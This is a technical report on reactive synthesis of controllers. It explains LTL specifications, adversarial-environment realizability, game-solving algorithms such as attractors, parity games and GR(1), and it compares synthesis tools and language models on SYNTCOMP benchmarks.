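# Synthesizing safe controllers for AI agents by treating the environment as an adversary

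## Controllers, specifications and an environment that may do anything

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a specification, which describes acceptable behaviour in a formal language. An algorithm either produces a controller that meets the specification whatever its environment does, or proves that no such controller exists. A reactive system keeps exchanging signals with its environment and has no natural end point. Examples include a traffic light, a bus arbiter on a chip and the software that steers a robot. A program that sorts a list and stops is not reactive. Finkbeiner's lecture notes, *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, list circuits, device drivers, robots and manufacturing plants among the things engineers have built this way.

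In this report, the controller is the rule that determines the next output from everything observed so far. Papers also call it the system, the agent or the strategy. The environment is everything that sets the controller's inputs, which can include people, other programs, physical events and chance. The specification formally defines which sequences of inputs and outputs are acceptable.

A simple example shows most of the difficulties in reactive synthesis. A courier robot works between two rooms, A and B, joined by a single door that it cannot operate. It must keep visiting both rooms for as long as it runs, and it must never drive at a shut door. In each time step, the door is open or shut (the input, written *open*), and the robot either drives through the doorway into the other room or stays where it is (the output, written *go*).

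### Church's problem

The logician Alonzo Church posed the general problem for circuits in 1957, by Finkbeiner's dating. Inputs and outputs are signals that are on or off. A controller is a function *f* that takes the finite sequence of inputs so far and returns a setting of the outputs. Given an infinite sequence of inputs, it produces an infinite sequence of outputs, and the two side by side form a record of the run called a trace. A specification is a set of traces, and a controller is correct if every infinite input sequence produces a trace in that set. Church wanted a procedure that decides whether a correct *f* exists and builds one if it does.

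Finkbeiner gives the example of an arbiter for a communication bus shared by two clients. Each client raises a request when it wants the bus, and the arbiter must eventually grant every request without ever granting both clients the bus at once. One solution is a five-state machine that keeps track of who has asked. Finkbeiner points out a much simpler solution, which ignores the requests and grants the bus to each client in turn, forever. It is also correct, because the specification doesn't forbid granting the bus to a client that hasn't requested it. A synthesis algorithm may return either machine.

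Julius Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as a game between the environment and the controller. In each round, the environment sets the inputs and the controller sets the outputs. The rounds continue forever, and the controller wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the specification, so a correct controller is the same thing as a winning strategy. An algorithm can solve the game because it has finitely many positions.

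### A logic for behaviour over time

Church's successors wrote specifications in a second-order logic that made the computation impractical. In the late 1980s Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner restated the problem for linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli had proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, and most work since has used their version. An LTL formula is true or false at each step of an infinite trace, and a trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first step. LTL specifications rely mainly on four operators.

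| Formula | True at a step if | For the courier |
|---|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step | X open: the door is open one step from now |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step | F b: the robot gets to room B eventually |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step | G(go → open): the robot drives only when the door is open |
| p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that | ¬go U open: the robot stays put until the door opens, and the door does open |

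Only X and U are basic. F p abbreviates "true U p", and G p abbreviates ¬F¬p. The operators nest, and the combination that matters most is GF p: at every step, p is true now or still to come. That is the same as saying that p is true infinitely often. With *a* for "the robot is in room A" and *b* for "the robot is in room B", the courier's whole task reads

G(go → open) ∧ GF a ∧ GF b.

The first part of this formula is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. The other two parts are liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, in this case over and over. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) gives the exact definitions. If a trace violates a safety property, it does so by some finite step, and no continuation from there can satisfy the property. With a liveness property, every finite beginning has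 some continuation that satisfies it, so a robot that has sat in room A for a year has not yet violated GF b. Some formulas, such as p U q, combine the two kinds: p must hold until q does, and q must eventually hold.

For tasks that end, such as a single delivery, researchers use LTLf, which is linear temporal logic interpreted over finite sequences. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) defines a controller as successful if, for every infinite input sequence, the trace reaches a point where the trace so far satisfies the formula.

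### The adversary is a quantifier

In the talk *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, Pnueli (2006) recalled that around 1981 Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson, who were synthesizing programs from different temporal logics, had both concluded that a specification is realizable exactly when it is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace makes the formula true. Their methods found such a trace and derived a program from it. The resulting program works only if the environment supplies exactly the inputs in that trace. Pnueli credits Rosner with correcting this in 1988 by requiring the guarantee to hold against all possible environments, including adversarial ones.

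So a specification φ is realizable if

there is a controller *f* such that, for every input sequence, the trace of *f* on that sequence satisfies φ.

The designer chooses the controller's outputs but not its inputs, so the outputs are quantified with "there is" and the inputs with "for every". The environment is adversarial only because of this "for every", and describing it as an opponent that "wants" the robot to fail is a convenient way to read the quantifier.

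The courier's task is satisfiable, because all three parts of the formula hold if the door stays open forever and the robot drives back and forth. It is also unrealizable, because if the environment never opens the door, the robot can only ram it or stay in room A, and both break the specification. Pnueli's arbiter fails in the same way. Under its protocol, a grant stays up until the client drops its request, so a client that never releases the bus starves the others, and no arbiter can prevent that.

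A formula can also be unrealizable because it requires foresight. For example, if the robot has a lamp, G(lamp ↔ X open) requires the lamp to be lit exactly when the door will be open one step later. Many traces satisfy this by luck, but no controller can enforce it, because the door can always do the opposite of what the lamp indicated. Pnueli calls this kind of foresight "clairvoyance". In *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, Abadi, Lamport and Wolper describe the general mistake as specifying the behaviour of a part of the universe outside the implementor's control. They give a simple criterion for safety properties, which are unrealizable if there is some sequence of states in which the environment makes the bad thing happen. They note that it is much harder to tell whether a liveness requirement constrains the environment.

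For specifications written in LTL, this standard is no harsher than one that lets the implementor know in advance exactly how each deterministic environment will behave. Abadi and his co-authors called the second standard weak realizability. It requires only that the specification can be met in each of those environments separately, which looks far easier than building one controller for a totally unpredictable environment. The equivalence addresses the objection that the first standard is too harsh because a designer usually knows something about the environment. The proof uses Donald Martin's 1975 theorem that one of the two players has a winning strategy in a very broad class of infinite games. If no controller wins, then a single environment strategy defeats every controller. This strategy, called a counterstrategy, also explains why the specification failed.

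The lamp example shows that an adversarial environment can be very simple. Suppose the door is wired to open one step after the lamp is dark and shut one step after the lamp is lit. This door has one bit of memory and no intentions, but it defeats every controller, even one whose designer knows how the door is wired.

Knowledge does help if it rules out environments like that one. *Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments*, by Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues, studies environments with a limited number of internal states. With a single state, the door has two possible behaviours, always open and always shut. A designer who knows which of the two it is can satisfy the lamp formula by leaving the lamp permanently on or permanently off, but a designer who doesn't know still fails, because the lamp's first setting is wrong for one of the two doors. The paper proves that a gap of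 this kind between knowing the environment and not knowing it exists for every finite bound on the environment's size.

### Assumptions and guarantees

The usual remedy is to write down what the environment can be relied on to do. Lamport and Abadi (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, put the form as "E implies M", with E for what we assume of the environment and M for what the system then guarantees. For the courier, one modest assumption is enough:

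GF open → (G(go → open) ∧ GF a ∧ GF b).

Under the assumption, the door is open infinitely often, but there is no limit on how long it may stay shut between openings. If the robot can see the door before deciding whether to move, a very simple controller wins by driving when the door is open and waiting otherwise. The robot never drives at a shut door, and it crosses infinitely often because the door opens infinitely often. Each crossing takes it to the other room, so it visits both rooms infinitely often. The controller can't guarantee how soon parcels will arrive, since that depends on how long the door stays shut.

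An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so if the door jams shut for good, the formula above holds whatever the robot does, and the robot's behavior is no longer guaranteed. A controller that satisfies the formula still won't ram a door that seems stuck. GF open is a liveness property, so it can't definitely fail at any finite moment, and if the door later worked normally, a robot that had rammed it would have broken its guarantee. Other assumptions can fail at a definite moment, and these need more care because the formula then holds whatever the robot does next.

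The environment must also be able to enforce any assumption made about it. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) requires that at least one environment strategy enforce the assumption no matter what the controller does. GF open meets this requirement because the door can open regardless of the robot. "The robot visits room B infinitely often" would fail, because the robot could falsify it by staying at home.

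### Who moves first

The courier won only because it saw the door before moving. The game has two versions, named after Mealy and Moore state machines, which differ in whether the controller sees the current input before acting. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) gives the current definitions. Under Mealy semantics, the output at step *j* may depend on all inputs up to and including step *j*. Under Moore semantics, it may depend only on inputs up to step *j* − 1, so the controller chooses its output before the environment chooses its input.

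If the courier robot must commit to its move before the environment sets the door, no controller can meet the guarantee, even under the assumption that the door is open infinitely often. The environment can keep the door open as long as the robot commits to waiting, shut it in the step when the robot first commits to driving, and keep it open forever after that. A robot that never commits to driving stays in room A forever, and one that does commit hits the door. The door is open infinitely often in both cases, so the assumption holds but the guarantee fails.

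The argument depends on the rule against ramming. Without that rule, driving at a shut door would only leave the robot where it was, and the commit-first robot could win by trying at every step, because some of its attempts must coincide with an open door. It could also win under the stronger assumption that an open door always stays open until the robot has driven through. The robot could then wait until it saw the door open and safely drive through in the next step.

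*Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (2011) gives the standard example, G(r ↔ g), which requires the output g to equal the input r at every step. A controller that sees r first can copy it, but one that moves first has to guess. Seeing the current input never hurts a controller, because it can ignore that input. *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (2023), which describes a standard file format for synthesis problems, states that every specification realizable under Moore semantics (the controller moves first) is also realizable under Mealy semantics (the controller sees the current input first), but the converse fails. The format therefore requires each specification to declare which semantics it uses. The environment moves first in the games of Bloem and colleagues, while the agent moves first in those of Aminof and colleagues.

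*Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann, 2018) describes a mechanical translation between the two versions. If every output y in the formula is replaced by X y, a specification that was realizable for a controller that sees the environment's move first becomes realizable for one that commits first. For the courier, the rule "drive only if the door is open" becomes "drive only if the door was open one step ago". The new rule is realizable, but it may not keep the robot safe. That depends on how far a door can swing in one time step, and the formula contains no information about the hinges or the sensor delay.

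Turn-taking is itself an idealization. Abadi and colleagues observe that a real environment can act at any time. If nothing stops it from acting continually, even the specification "this register eventually equals 1" is unrealizable, because the system may never get a chance to write to the register. The LTL game avoids this problem by giving the controller a move in every round.

### Testing, verification and planning

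A test runs a finished controller on some finite input sequences, so it can catch the courier robot ramming a door. It cannot catch a violation of GF b, because any finite run can be continued so that the robot visits room B infinitely often. It also doesn't show how the controller behaves on untested sequences.

Verification, or model checking, covers every input sequence, but someone has to supply the controller first. As Bloem and colleagues explain, only the inputs vary in verification, and the algorithm searches for one path that leads to an error. In synthesis the outputs are open as well, so the search becomes a game. Pnueli's talk illustrates the extra work with the specification x = y², where checking a proposed y takes one multiplication but finding the square root takes an algorithm. Synthesis therefore takes more computation. The uses Pnueli lists for it include building small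 components and revealing unrealizable specifications before anyone writes code.

Planners differ in which outcomes their plans must handle. Some work from a forecast (the door is open from nine to five) and look for a plan that succeeds if the forecast comes true. This is close to what Wolper and Emerson did, and it carries the same risk of failure when the door doesn't follow the forecast. Other planners require "strong" plans, which must reach the goal whatever the outcome of each action. Both Aminof and colleagues and Cao and colleagues treat this kind of planning as closely related to synthesis. Cao and colleagues also state the main complaint against the adversarial standard, which is that real environments are rarely fully adversarial and the standard method is all-or-nothing. Without any assumption about the door, the method reports that the courier's task is "unrealizable" and returns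 no controller, even for an office where people go through that door all day.

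## How the game is solved

An algorithm solves a synthesis game by computing the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can force the specification to hold. Each state records everything that matters for the rest of play: which room the robot is in, whether the door is open, and any part of the past that the specification refers to. If the starting state is in the winning region, the specification is realizable and the same computation yields a controller; otherwise, the environment has a counterstrategy.

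The algorithms below all build on one operation, the controllable predecessor. For a set S of states, CPre(S) contains the states from which the controller can force the next state into S. When the controller sees the input before it acts, as the courier sees the door, the definition is

CPre(S) = { s : for every input x there is an output y that leads from s into S }.

Only inputs and outputs that the rules of the game allow count here. If the controller has to act first, the quantifiers swap, so the controller needs a single output y that leads into S for every input x. Mealy and Moore semantics differ only in this order, and the rest of each algorithm stays the same.

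### The courier's battery

Suppose the courier robot's dock is at one end of a corridor, and the robot can be at distance 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 from it. The battery has a capacity of 8 units. In each time step the robot moves one place along the corridor or waits. Each move, and each wait away from the dock, uses one unit, or two if the environment chooses (for example, because of a heavy parcel or a thick carpet). The robot finds out which only afterwards. Waiting on the dock uses no energy, and the dock fills the battery to 8 whenever the robot arrives or waits there. The specification is that the robot is never stranded, which happens if a step needs more energy than the battery has left.

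Five distances and nine charge levels (0 to 8) give 45 states, plus one for "stranded". Since the specification is a safety property, the algorithm starts from all 45 states and repeatedly deletes those from which the controller can't be sure of landing on a surviving state one step later:

W₀ = all states except "stranded",  Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ ∩ CPre(Wₖ).

Round 1 deletes the eight states in which the robot is away from the dock with 0 or 1 units, because the environment can make the next step use two units. Round 2 deletes the states with 2 or 3 units at distance 2 or more. A robot there survives one step, but it may land on a state that round 1 deleted. At distance 1, two units are enough, because the next step takes the robot back to the dock. Round 3 deletes the states with 4 or 5 units at distances 3 and 4, and round 4 deletes those with 6 or 7 units at distance 4. Round 5 deletes nothing, so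 the algorithm stops.

After k rounds, the surviving states are those with

battery ≥ 2 · min(distance, k).

A state survives k rounds if the robot can last k more steps from it. In the worst case, this takes 2k units of charge, or less if the robot reaches the dock sooner. The formula, battery ≥ 2 · min(d, k) at distance d, follows by induction. Driving towards the dock is always the best move, because being closer never raises the charge needed. So a state survives round k + 1 if its battery minus 2 is at least 2 · min(d − 1, k), that is, if its battery is at least 2 · min(d, k + 1). From round 4 on, the condition is battery ≥ 2 · d. This is the winning region, which contains 25 of the 45 states.

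The controller can now make any move that is sure to keep the robot in the winning region. If the robot leaves the dock with 8 units, it reaches distance 2 with at least 4 and has to turn round. It can't go on to distance 3 even if both steps out used only one unit each, because it would have 6 units left, the next step might use two, and distance 3 requires 6. The safe range is therefore 2. The winning region also contains four states further out (6, 7 or 8 units at distance 3, and 8 units at distance 4), but the robot can't reach them from the dock.

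If every step were certain to use one unit of battery, the condition would be battery ≥ distance and the range would be 4. Planning for the worst case halves the range to 2, however rarely a step uses two units. Suppose one step in a hundred does, independently of the others. A robot that always drove to distance 3 and back would be stranded only if at least three of its six steps used two units, which happens on about two trips in 100,000. A robot that always drove to distance 4 and back would be stranded if even one step used two units, which happens on nearly 8% of trips. The game rules out both trips because it doesn't take probabilities into account.

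### Reaching a goal

For a reachability property ("get to the target at some point") the algorithm works in the other direction. It starts with the target states T and adds states from which the controller can force its way in:

R₀ = T,  Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ CPre(Rₖ).

Rₖ is then the set of states from which the controller can force a visit to T within k steps. The final set is called the attractor of T. The controller gets a strategy from this set by recording the round in which each state was added and always moving to a state added in an earlier round.

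When the dock is the target, the loop first adds the states at distance 1 with at least 2 units, then those at distance 2 with at least 4, and so on.

| Rounds | States left when the goal is never to be stranded | States gathered when the goal is to reach the dock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 9 |
| 1 | 37 | 16 |
| 2 | 31 | 21 |
| 3 | 27 | 24 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 |

The two columns end up the same because the robot loses charge with every step in the corridor, so it can avoid ever being stranded only if it can get home. If it could wait in the corridor without losing charge, the columns would differ.

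In every such game, the states that the safety loop deletes are exactly those from which the environment can force the bad event. Solving the controller's safety game therefore also solves the environment's reachability game, because the deleted states form the environment's attractor. For example, if a robot is 3 steps from home with 5 units of charge and the environment makes every step use two units, the charge falls to 3, then 1, which is too little for the last step.

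Both loops end at a fixpoint, a set that another pass leaves unchanged. The loop that deletes states finds the greatest fixpoint, written ν, and the loop that adds states finds the least, written μ. More complicated specifications require nesting several of these loops.

### From a formula to a parity game

Neither loop alone can solve a game with the goal "visit both rooms infinitely often". The standard approach translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) explains that every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic parity automaton, and that combining this automaton with the game graph produces a parity game. Each state of the parity game pairs a state of the original game with a state of the automaton.

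A parity game assigns a numerical priority to every state. The controller wins a run if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For example, GF open → GF b (if the door opens infinitely often, the robot is in room B infinitely often) needs three priorities: 2 when the robot is in room B, 1 when it is elsewhere and the door is open, and 0 otherwise. If the robot keeps returning to B, the highest recurring priority is 2 and the controller wins. If the robot stops returning while the door keeps opening, the highest recurring priority is 1 and the controller loses. If the robot stops returning and the door eventually stays shut, the highest recurring priority is 0 and the controller wins because the assumption about the door has failed. For the full task, the automaton also tracks which room the robot must visit next and assigns priority 2 when the robot reaches it.

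In this form the controller needs no memory beyond what the automaton stores. Whichever player can win a parity game can do so by choosing each move from the current state alone, a property *Lasso Games* (2026) calls positional determinacy. The paper also covers an easier game in which the highest priority seen at any point decides the winner. An algorithm that computes attractors to the highest priorities solves that game in polynomial time. Ordinary parity games are harder because a high priority seen early may never recur. A direct method therefore nests one fixpoint loop inside another for each priority, and reruns the inner loops whenever an outer one changes.

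The automaton must also be deterministic, and making it so takes much of the computation. The simplest translation of LTL gives an automaton that may guess. For G(lamp ↔ X open), which requires the lamp to be on exactly when the door will be open at the next step, the automaton guesses whether the door will be open and checks the guess one step later. This works on a finished trace, where a right guess exists, but in a game the future hasn't happened yet. A deterministic automaton instead tracks every guess that is still possible.

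### Why LTL synthesis takes doubly exponential time

For a formula of length n, the guessing automaton can have around 2ⁿ states. Determinizing it requires a state for each possible combination of these, so the deterministic automaton can have around 2^(2ⁿ) states. The real exponents are somewhat larger, because tracking a plain set of states isn't enough for infinite traces. *Finite-trace and generalized-reactivity specifications in temporal synthesis* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2023) identifies this determinization step as the reason LTL synthesis algorithms scale badly.

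A small task shows that a cleverer translation can't avoid the blow-up in general. The courier hears a list of room codes, each n bits long, then a marker, then one more code, and it must report whether that last code was on the list. A formula of length about n² can specify this by requiring the answer "yes" exactly when some earlier code agrees with the last one in every bit. The controller has to remember which codes it has heard. There are 2ⁿ possible codes and so 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of them. Each set needs its own memory state, because any two sets differ in some code and the environment may send that code last. The number of sets is about 4.3 billion for 5-bit codes and has 309 digits for 10-bit codes. A procedure that writes the controller out state by state needs at least one step per state.

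Merely deciding whether a controller exists is just as hard in the worst case. LTL synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time, meaning that it can be solved within that time and that every other problem solvable within that time can be translated efficiently into it. In the usual proof, the controller must write out the run of an abstract computer with exponentially large memory. The environment picks a branch wherever the computation splits, and any mistake in the run violates a short formula.

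This lower bound does not depend on any unproved hypothesis, so it would hold even if P equaled NP. The time hierarchy theorem of 1965 shows that some problems solvable in doubly exponential time have no singly exponential algorithm. Because LTL synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time, it has no such algorithm either.

Other lower bounds for games are less secure. A Rabin game has k pairs of state sets, and the controller wins if, for some pair, play visits one set infinitely often and the other only finitely often. *Rabin Games Revisited* (2026) cites a result that no algorithm solves such a game with n states in time 2^o(k log k) · n^O(1) if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. That hypothesis held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, and its refutation appeared on 26 October 2026 in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.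 The Rabin bound has therefore lost its support, but the refutation doesn't automatically give a faster algorithm for Rabin games. It also doesn't affect the bound for LTL synthesis.

Parity games can now be solved much faster. In 2017, Calude, Jain and colleagues showed in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* that a game with n states and m priorities can be solved in about n^(log m + 6) steps, which is only slightly worse than polynomial. In *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, Soleymani and Farina (2026) proved a similar bound for simple stochastic games, a harder class in which some moves are random. At about the same time, OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for several related games, which are listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

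A polynomial algorithm for finding the best strategy in stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information followed within weeks, as *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports. Soleymani and Farina describe a chain of reductions from parity games to simple stochastic games, so if the new algorithm covers all simple stochastic games, parity games can also be solved in polynomial time. Van der Heijden (2025) had already announced a polynomial algorithm for parity games directly, in *Attractors Is All You Need*, but Soleymani and Farina, writing a year later, mention only quasipolynomial algorithms as known.

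The new algorithms don't make LTL synthesis much easier in the worst case. They run in polynomial or nearly polynomial time in the size of the game, but the translation has already made the game doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Even the old nested loops stay within doubly exponential time overall. Real specifications are rarely the worst case, so these bounds don't predict how well tools handle them.

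### GR(1): a restricted logic with a small game

Roderick Bloem, Barbara Jobstmann, Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar took another way round the problem in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*. They restricted the formulas so that no expensive translation is necessary. Their fragment, Generalized Reactivity of rank 1 or GR(1), has a fixed shape, which Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, write out in full. With slightly simpler letters, it is

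(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF P₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Pₘ) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF Q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Qₙ).

The left side lists the assumptions about the environment (e), and the right side lists the guarantees of the system (s). θ describes how a run may start, and ρ describes which changes are legal from one step to the next. Each P or Q is a condition on a single step that must be true infinitely often. For the courier, P₁ is "the door is open", Q₁ is "the robot is in room A", Q₂ is "the robot is in room B", and ρˢ lets the robot change rooms only through an open door.

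"Rank 1" means that there is one such implication. For example, a robot might have to visit the lab infinitely often if the lab door keeps opening, and the store infinitely often if the store door keeps opening. That specification contains two separate implications, so it doesn't fit the pattern. Other formulas can be rewritten to fit. For "every request eventually gets a grant", G(request → F grant), a designer can add a variable *pending* that is true while a request is waiting and then require GF ¬pending.

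The starting conditions and the legal changes define the board on which the game takes place. What remains to be won is the implication between the recurring conditions, and three priorities are enough for that, as they were for GF open → GF b. The algorithm correspondingly has three nested loops, however many assumptions and guarantees there are. For each guarantee j it computes

Zⱼ = μY. ⋃ᵢ νX. (Qⱼ ∩ CPre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∪ CPre(Y) ∪ (¬Pᵢ ∩ CPre(X)),

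where ⋃ᵢ combines the results for all the assumptions, Zₙ₊₁ stands for Z₁, and an outer greatest fixpoint covers all the Z sets together.

- The outer loop, over the Z sets, starts with all states and deletes those from which the controller can't reach goal Qⱼ and then carry on to the next goal. After the last goal it returns to the first.
- The middle loop, over Y, works outwards from Qⱼ in the same way as the attractor, adding states from which the controller can force progress.
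- The inner loop, over X, adds states in which the controller can't force progress but is stuck only for as long as some Pᵢ stays false. If it is stuck forever, the environment has broken assumption i, and the controller wins.

In the door example, each state records which room the robot is in and whether the door was open in the latest step, which gives four states: A-open, A-shut, B-open and B-shut. In each round, the environment sets the door open or shut, and the robot sees this and then drives or waits.

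When room B is the goal, Y is empty in the first pass of the middle loop. B-open and B-shut qualify because the robot is already there. A-shut qualifies through the inner loop because the robot waits while the door stays shut and drives to B-open when it opens. A-open doesn't qualify yet, because the environment is doing what is assumed of it when the door is open, and waiting doesn't bring the robot closer to room B. The second pass adds A-open, since the next state from there will be A-shut or B-open, which both joined in the first pass. The same happens for room A by symmetry. The outer loop deletes nothing, so all four states are winning, and the algorithm returns the controller that drives whenever the door is open.

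Without the assumption that the door keeps opening, the inner loop adds no states. The environment can keep the door shut, so the robot can't force a visit to B from any state in room A. The set for goal B therefore shrinks to the two states in B, and the set for goal A shrinks to the two states in A. In the next pass of the outer loop, a robot in B must be able to continue to a state that is winning for goal A, but it can't. Both sets become empty, and the algorithm reports that the task is unrealizable.

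De Giacomo and colleagues state that a GR(1) game can be solved in time quadratic in its size. The algorithm has three nested loops, but it avoids cubic time by starting inner loops from results it stored on earlier passes. Quadratic time is far faster than doubly exponential time, but "size" here means the number of game states, which doubles with every true-or-false variable in the specification. Thirty variables already give about a billion states. Tools therefore store sets of states as compact logical formulas and apply CPre to a whole set at once. Bloem and his co-authors give their quadratic bound as a number of these symbolic steps.

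The computation yields the whole winning region as well as a single controller, and this region usually leaves some choice of action. Georgescu and colleagues illustrate this with a pump in a mine. The pump must run in the step after the water is high and must be off in the step after methane is detected, and the specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. A controller that switches the pump on only for high water is correct. The winning region also permits pumping at other times when there is no methane, so a controller could save money by pumping when electricity is cheap.

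### Tasks that end

LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL, has the same syntax. In LTLf, X p requires that there is a next step and that p is true in it, so both X p and X ¬p are false at the last step of a trace.

The solution method is simpler than for infinite traces. An LTLf formula translates into an ordinary deterministic finite automaton, the kind programmers use to match text patterns. The automaton is in an accepting state exactly when the trace so far satisfies the formula. Synthesis therefore becomes a reachability game with the accepting states as its target, which one attractor computation solves. For "get to room B without driving at a shut door", three automaton states are enough: still on the way, arrived in room B, and drove at a shut door.

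In the worst case, LTLf synthesis is as hard as LTL synthesis. The controller that must store a list of room codes needs just as much memory when the run is finite, and De Giacomo and colleagues confirm that LTLf synthesis is also complete for doubly exponential time. They expect it to scale better in practice because the translation needs only the textbook method of tracking sets of states, followed by merging equivalent ones. This avoids the much harder determinization for infinite traces.

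Useful assumptions, such as "the door opens infinitely often", often concern infinite traces even when the task doesn't, which complicates the solution. De Giacomo and colleagues handle a GR(1) assumption of this kind by swapping the players' roles. They build the automaton for the task and define a new game in which the environment must satisfy the assumption while keeping the automaton out of its accepting states forever. They then solve this GR(1) game for the agent. They prove that the agent can carry out its task under the assumption exactly when it can defeat the environment in the new game. In the courier example, the environment has to keep opening the door without letting the robot through, and it fails the first time the door opens because the robot sees the open door and drives through.

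The method also allows separate safety conditions for the two players. The environment must satisfy its conditions forever, but the agent must satisfy its own only until it finishes the task. Suppose the courier robot must deliver one parcel at distance 4 and must not be stranded before then. If it starts with 8 units of energy, it can guarantee the delivery, because four steps use at most 8. Its range is 4 again, even against an environment that makes every step use as much energy as possible, but it may be left at the far end of the corridor with an empty battery. If the designer also requires the robot to return to the dock afterwards, the range drops back to 2.

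## What synthesis tools and language models can solve

Since 2014, the annual Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP) has tested synthesis tools on a shared collection of specifications. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* that the founders wanted better tools because industry had adopted model checking but not synthesis.

### What the competition counts as solved

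The competition's benchmarks come from participants' research, published papers and automatic generators. Many belong to families of adjustable size, such as a controller for n clients, and the organizers add larger members when the existing ones are too easy for more than one tool. The LTL track grew from 286 specifications in 2018 to 942 in 2021 and 1,586 in 2025. Most are small. In 2021 the median specification had four inputs and three outputs, though the maximums were 70 and 64. The winner solved between 90% and 98% of the track each year from 2018 to 2021, but these percentages are a poor measure of progress because the set kept getting harder.

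In the realizability part of the track, a tool only has to decide whether each specification is realizable. In the synthesis part, it must also output a controller for each realizable specification, as a circuit in the AIGER text format. Jacobs and colleagues report a time limit of 3,600 seconds per benchmark. The organizers run a model checker on every circuit and allow no wrong results. They assume a circuit is correct if it is too large to check, which had happened only a handful of times by 2021. A second ranking rewards small circuits.

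### Exploring only part of the game

A tool called Strix won the LTL tracks every year from 2018 until it stopped competing in 2023, and ltlsynt won them in 2025. Both translate the formula into a parity automaton and solve the resulting game. SemML does the same, and like Strix, it tries to avoid building the whole automaton. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes the current version.

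This can work because a winning controller may keep the play inside a small part of the game. The courier's battery game had 45 states besides "stranded", but a robot that starts on its dock with a full battery can satisfy the specification by waiting there forever. An algorithm that starts from that state and tries "wait" first needs to examine only that state. If it tries "drive" first, it may explore much of the corridor before finding this solution.

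SemML therefore alternates between adding states to the automaton and checking whether one player can already win within the part built so far. Each state has a label, made of LTL formulas, that describes what the rest of the trace must satisfy. SemML can work out the next states from this label alone, so it can add states one at a time. A machine-learning model uses the labels to estimate which choices are likely to win, and SemML explores those first. A second model estimates which player's options to explore first. Křetínský and colleagues trained both models on synthetic formulas, not on competition benchmarks. A bad estimate can slow the search but can't produce a wrong controller, because the game solver still has to establish that one player wins.

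Křetínský and colleagues ran four tools on 1,585 benchmarks from the 2025 competition, with a 30-minute limit for each. They counted the benchmarks each tool could decide, and those for which it could produce a solution as a Mealy machine (an explicit list of states and transitions) or a circuit.

| Tool | Yes-or-no answer | Mealy machine | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
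| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

All four tools solved 924 of the benchmarks in under 10 seconds, and 128 went unsolved. SemML's lead of 45 circuits over Strix therefore comes entirely from the other 533, which makes it larger than it looks. On benchmarks that took at least one tool more than 30 seconds, SemML was on average about 2.6 times as fast as Strix and 3.9 times as fast as ltlsynt. Judging by the quality scores, SemML's circuits were typically about 1.5 times the size of the smallest that any of the four tools found, compared with 1.4 times for Strix and 5 times for ltlsynt.

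### Language models on the same benchmarks

Two studies in 2026 gave the competition's specifications to general-purpose language models. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, March 2026) compared ltlsynt with OpenAI's GPT-5 and with Qwen, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The comparison used the 433 benchmarks from 2025 that the competition marks as realizable. Each system had 10 minutes per benchmark, which for the language models included checking their answers with the model checker nuXmv.

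GPT-5 had one attempt per benchmark, with medium reasoning and a cap on output length. It solved 150 benchmarks when writing AIGER circuits and 229 when writing SMV, the more readable input language of nuXmv. Qwen could try repeatedly until time ran out, but always with the same prompt and without feedback on its previous answer. It solved 4 benchmarks in AIGER and 50 in SMV. ltlsynt produced controllers for 396 benchmarks; nuXmv confirmed 354 of them and ran out of time on the other 42. ltlsynt's successes took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with almost two minutes for GPT-5's. The language models solved only five benchmarks that ltlsynt did not.

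The second study, *Natural Synthesis* (2026), by Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, came to the opposite conclusion in May. It covers all 1,586 benchmarks, including the unrealizable ones. GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at their highest reasoning settings, had to write either a controller or a counterstrategy in Verilog, a hardware design language. nuXmv then checked each answer, with a 10-minute limit. If it found a trace that broke the specification, the model received that trace and could repair its answer, up to twice.

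| Model | Solved at first attempt | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

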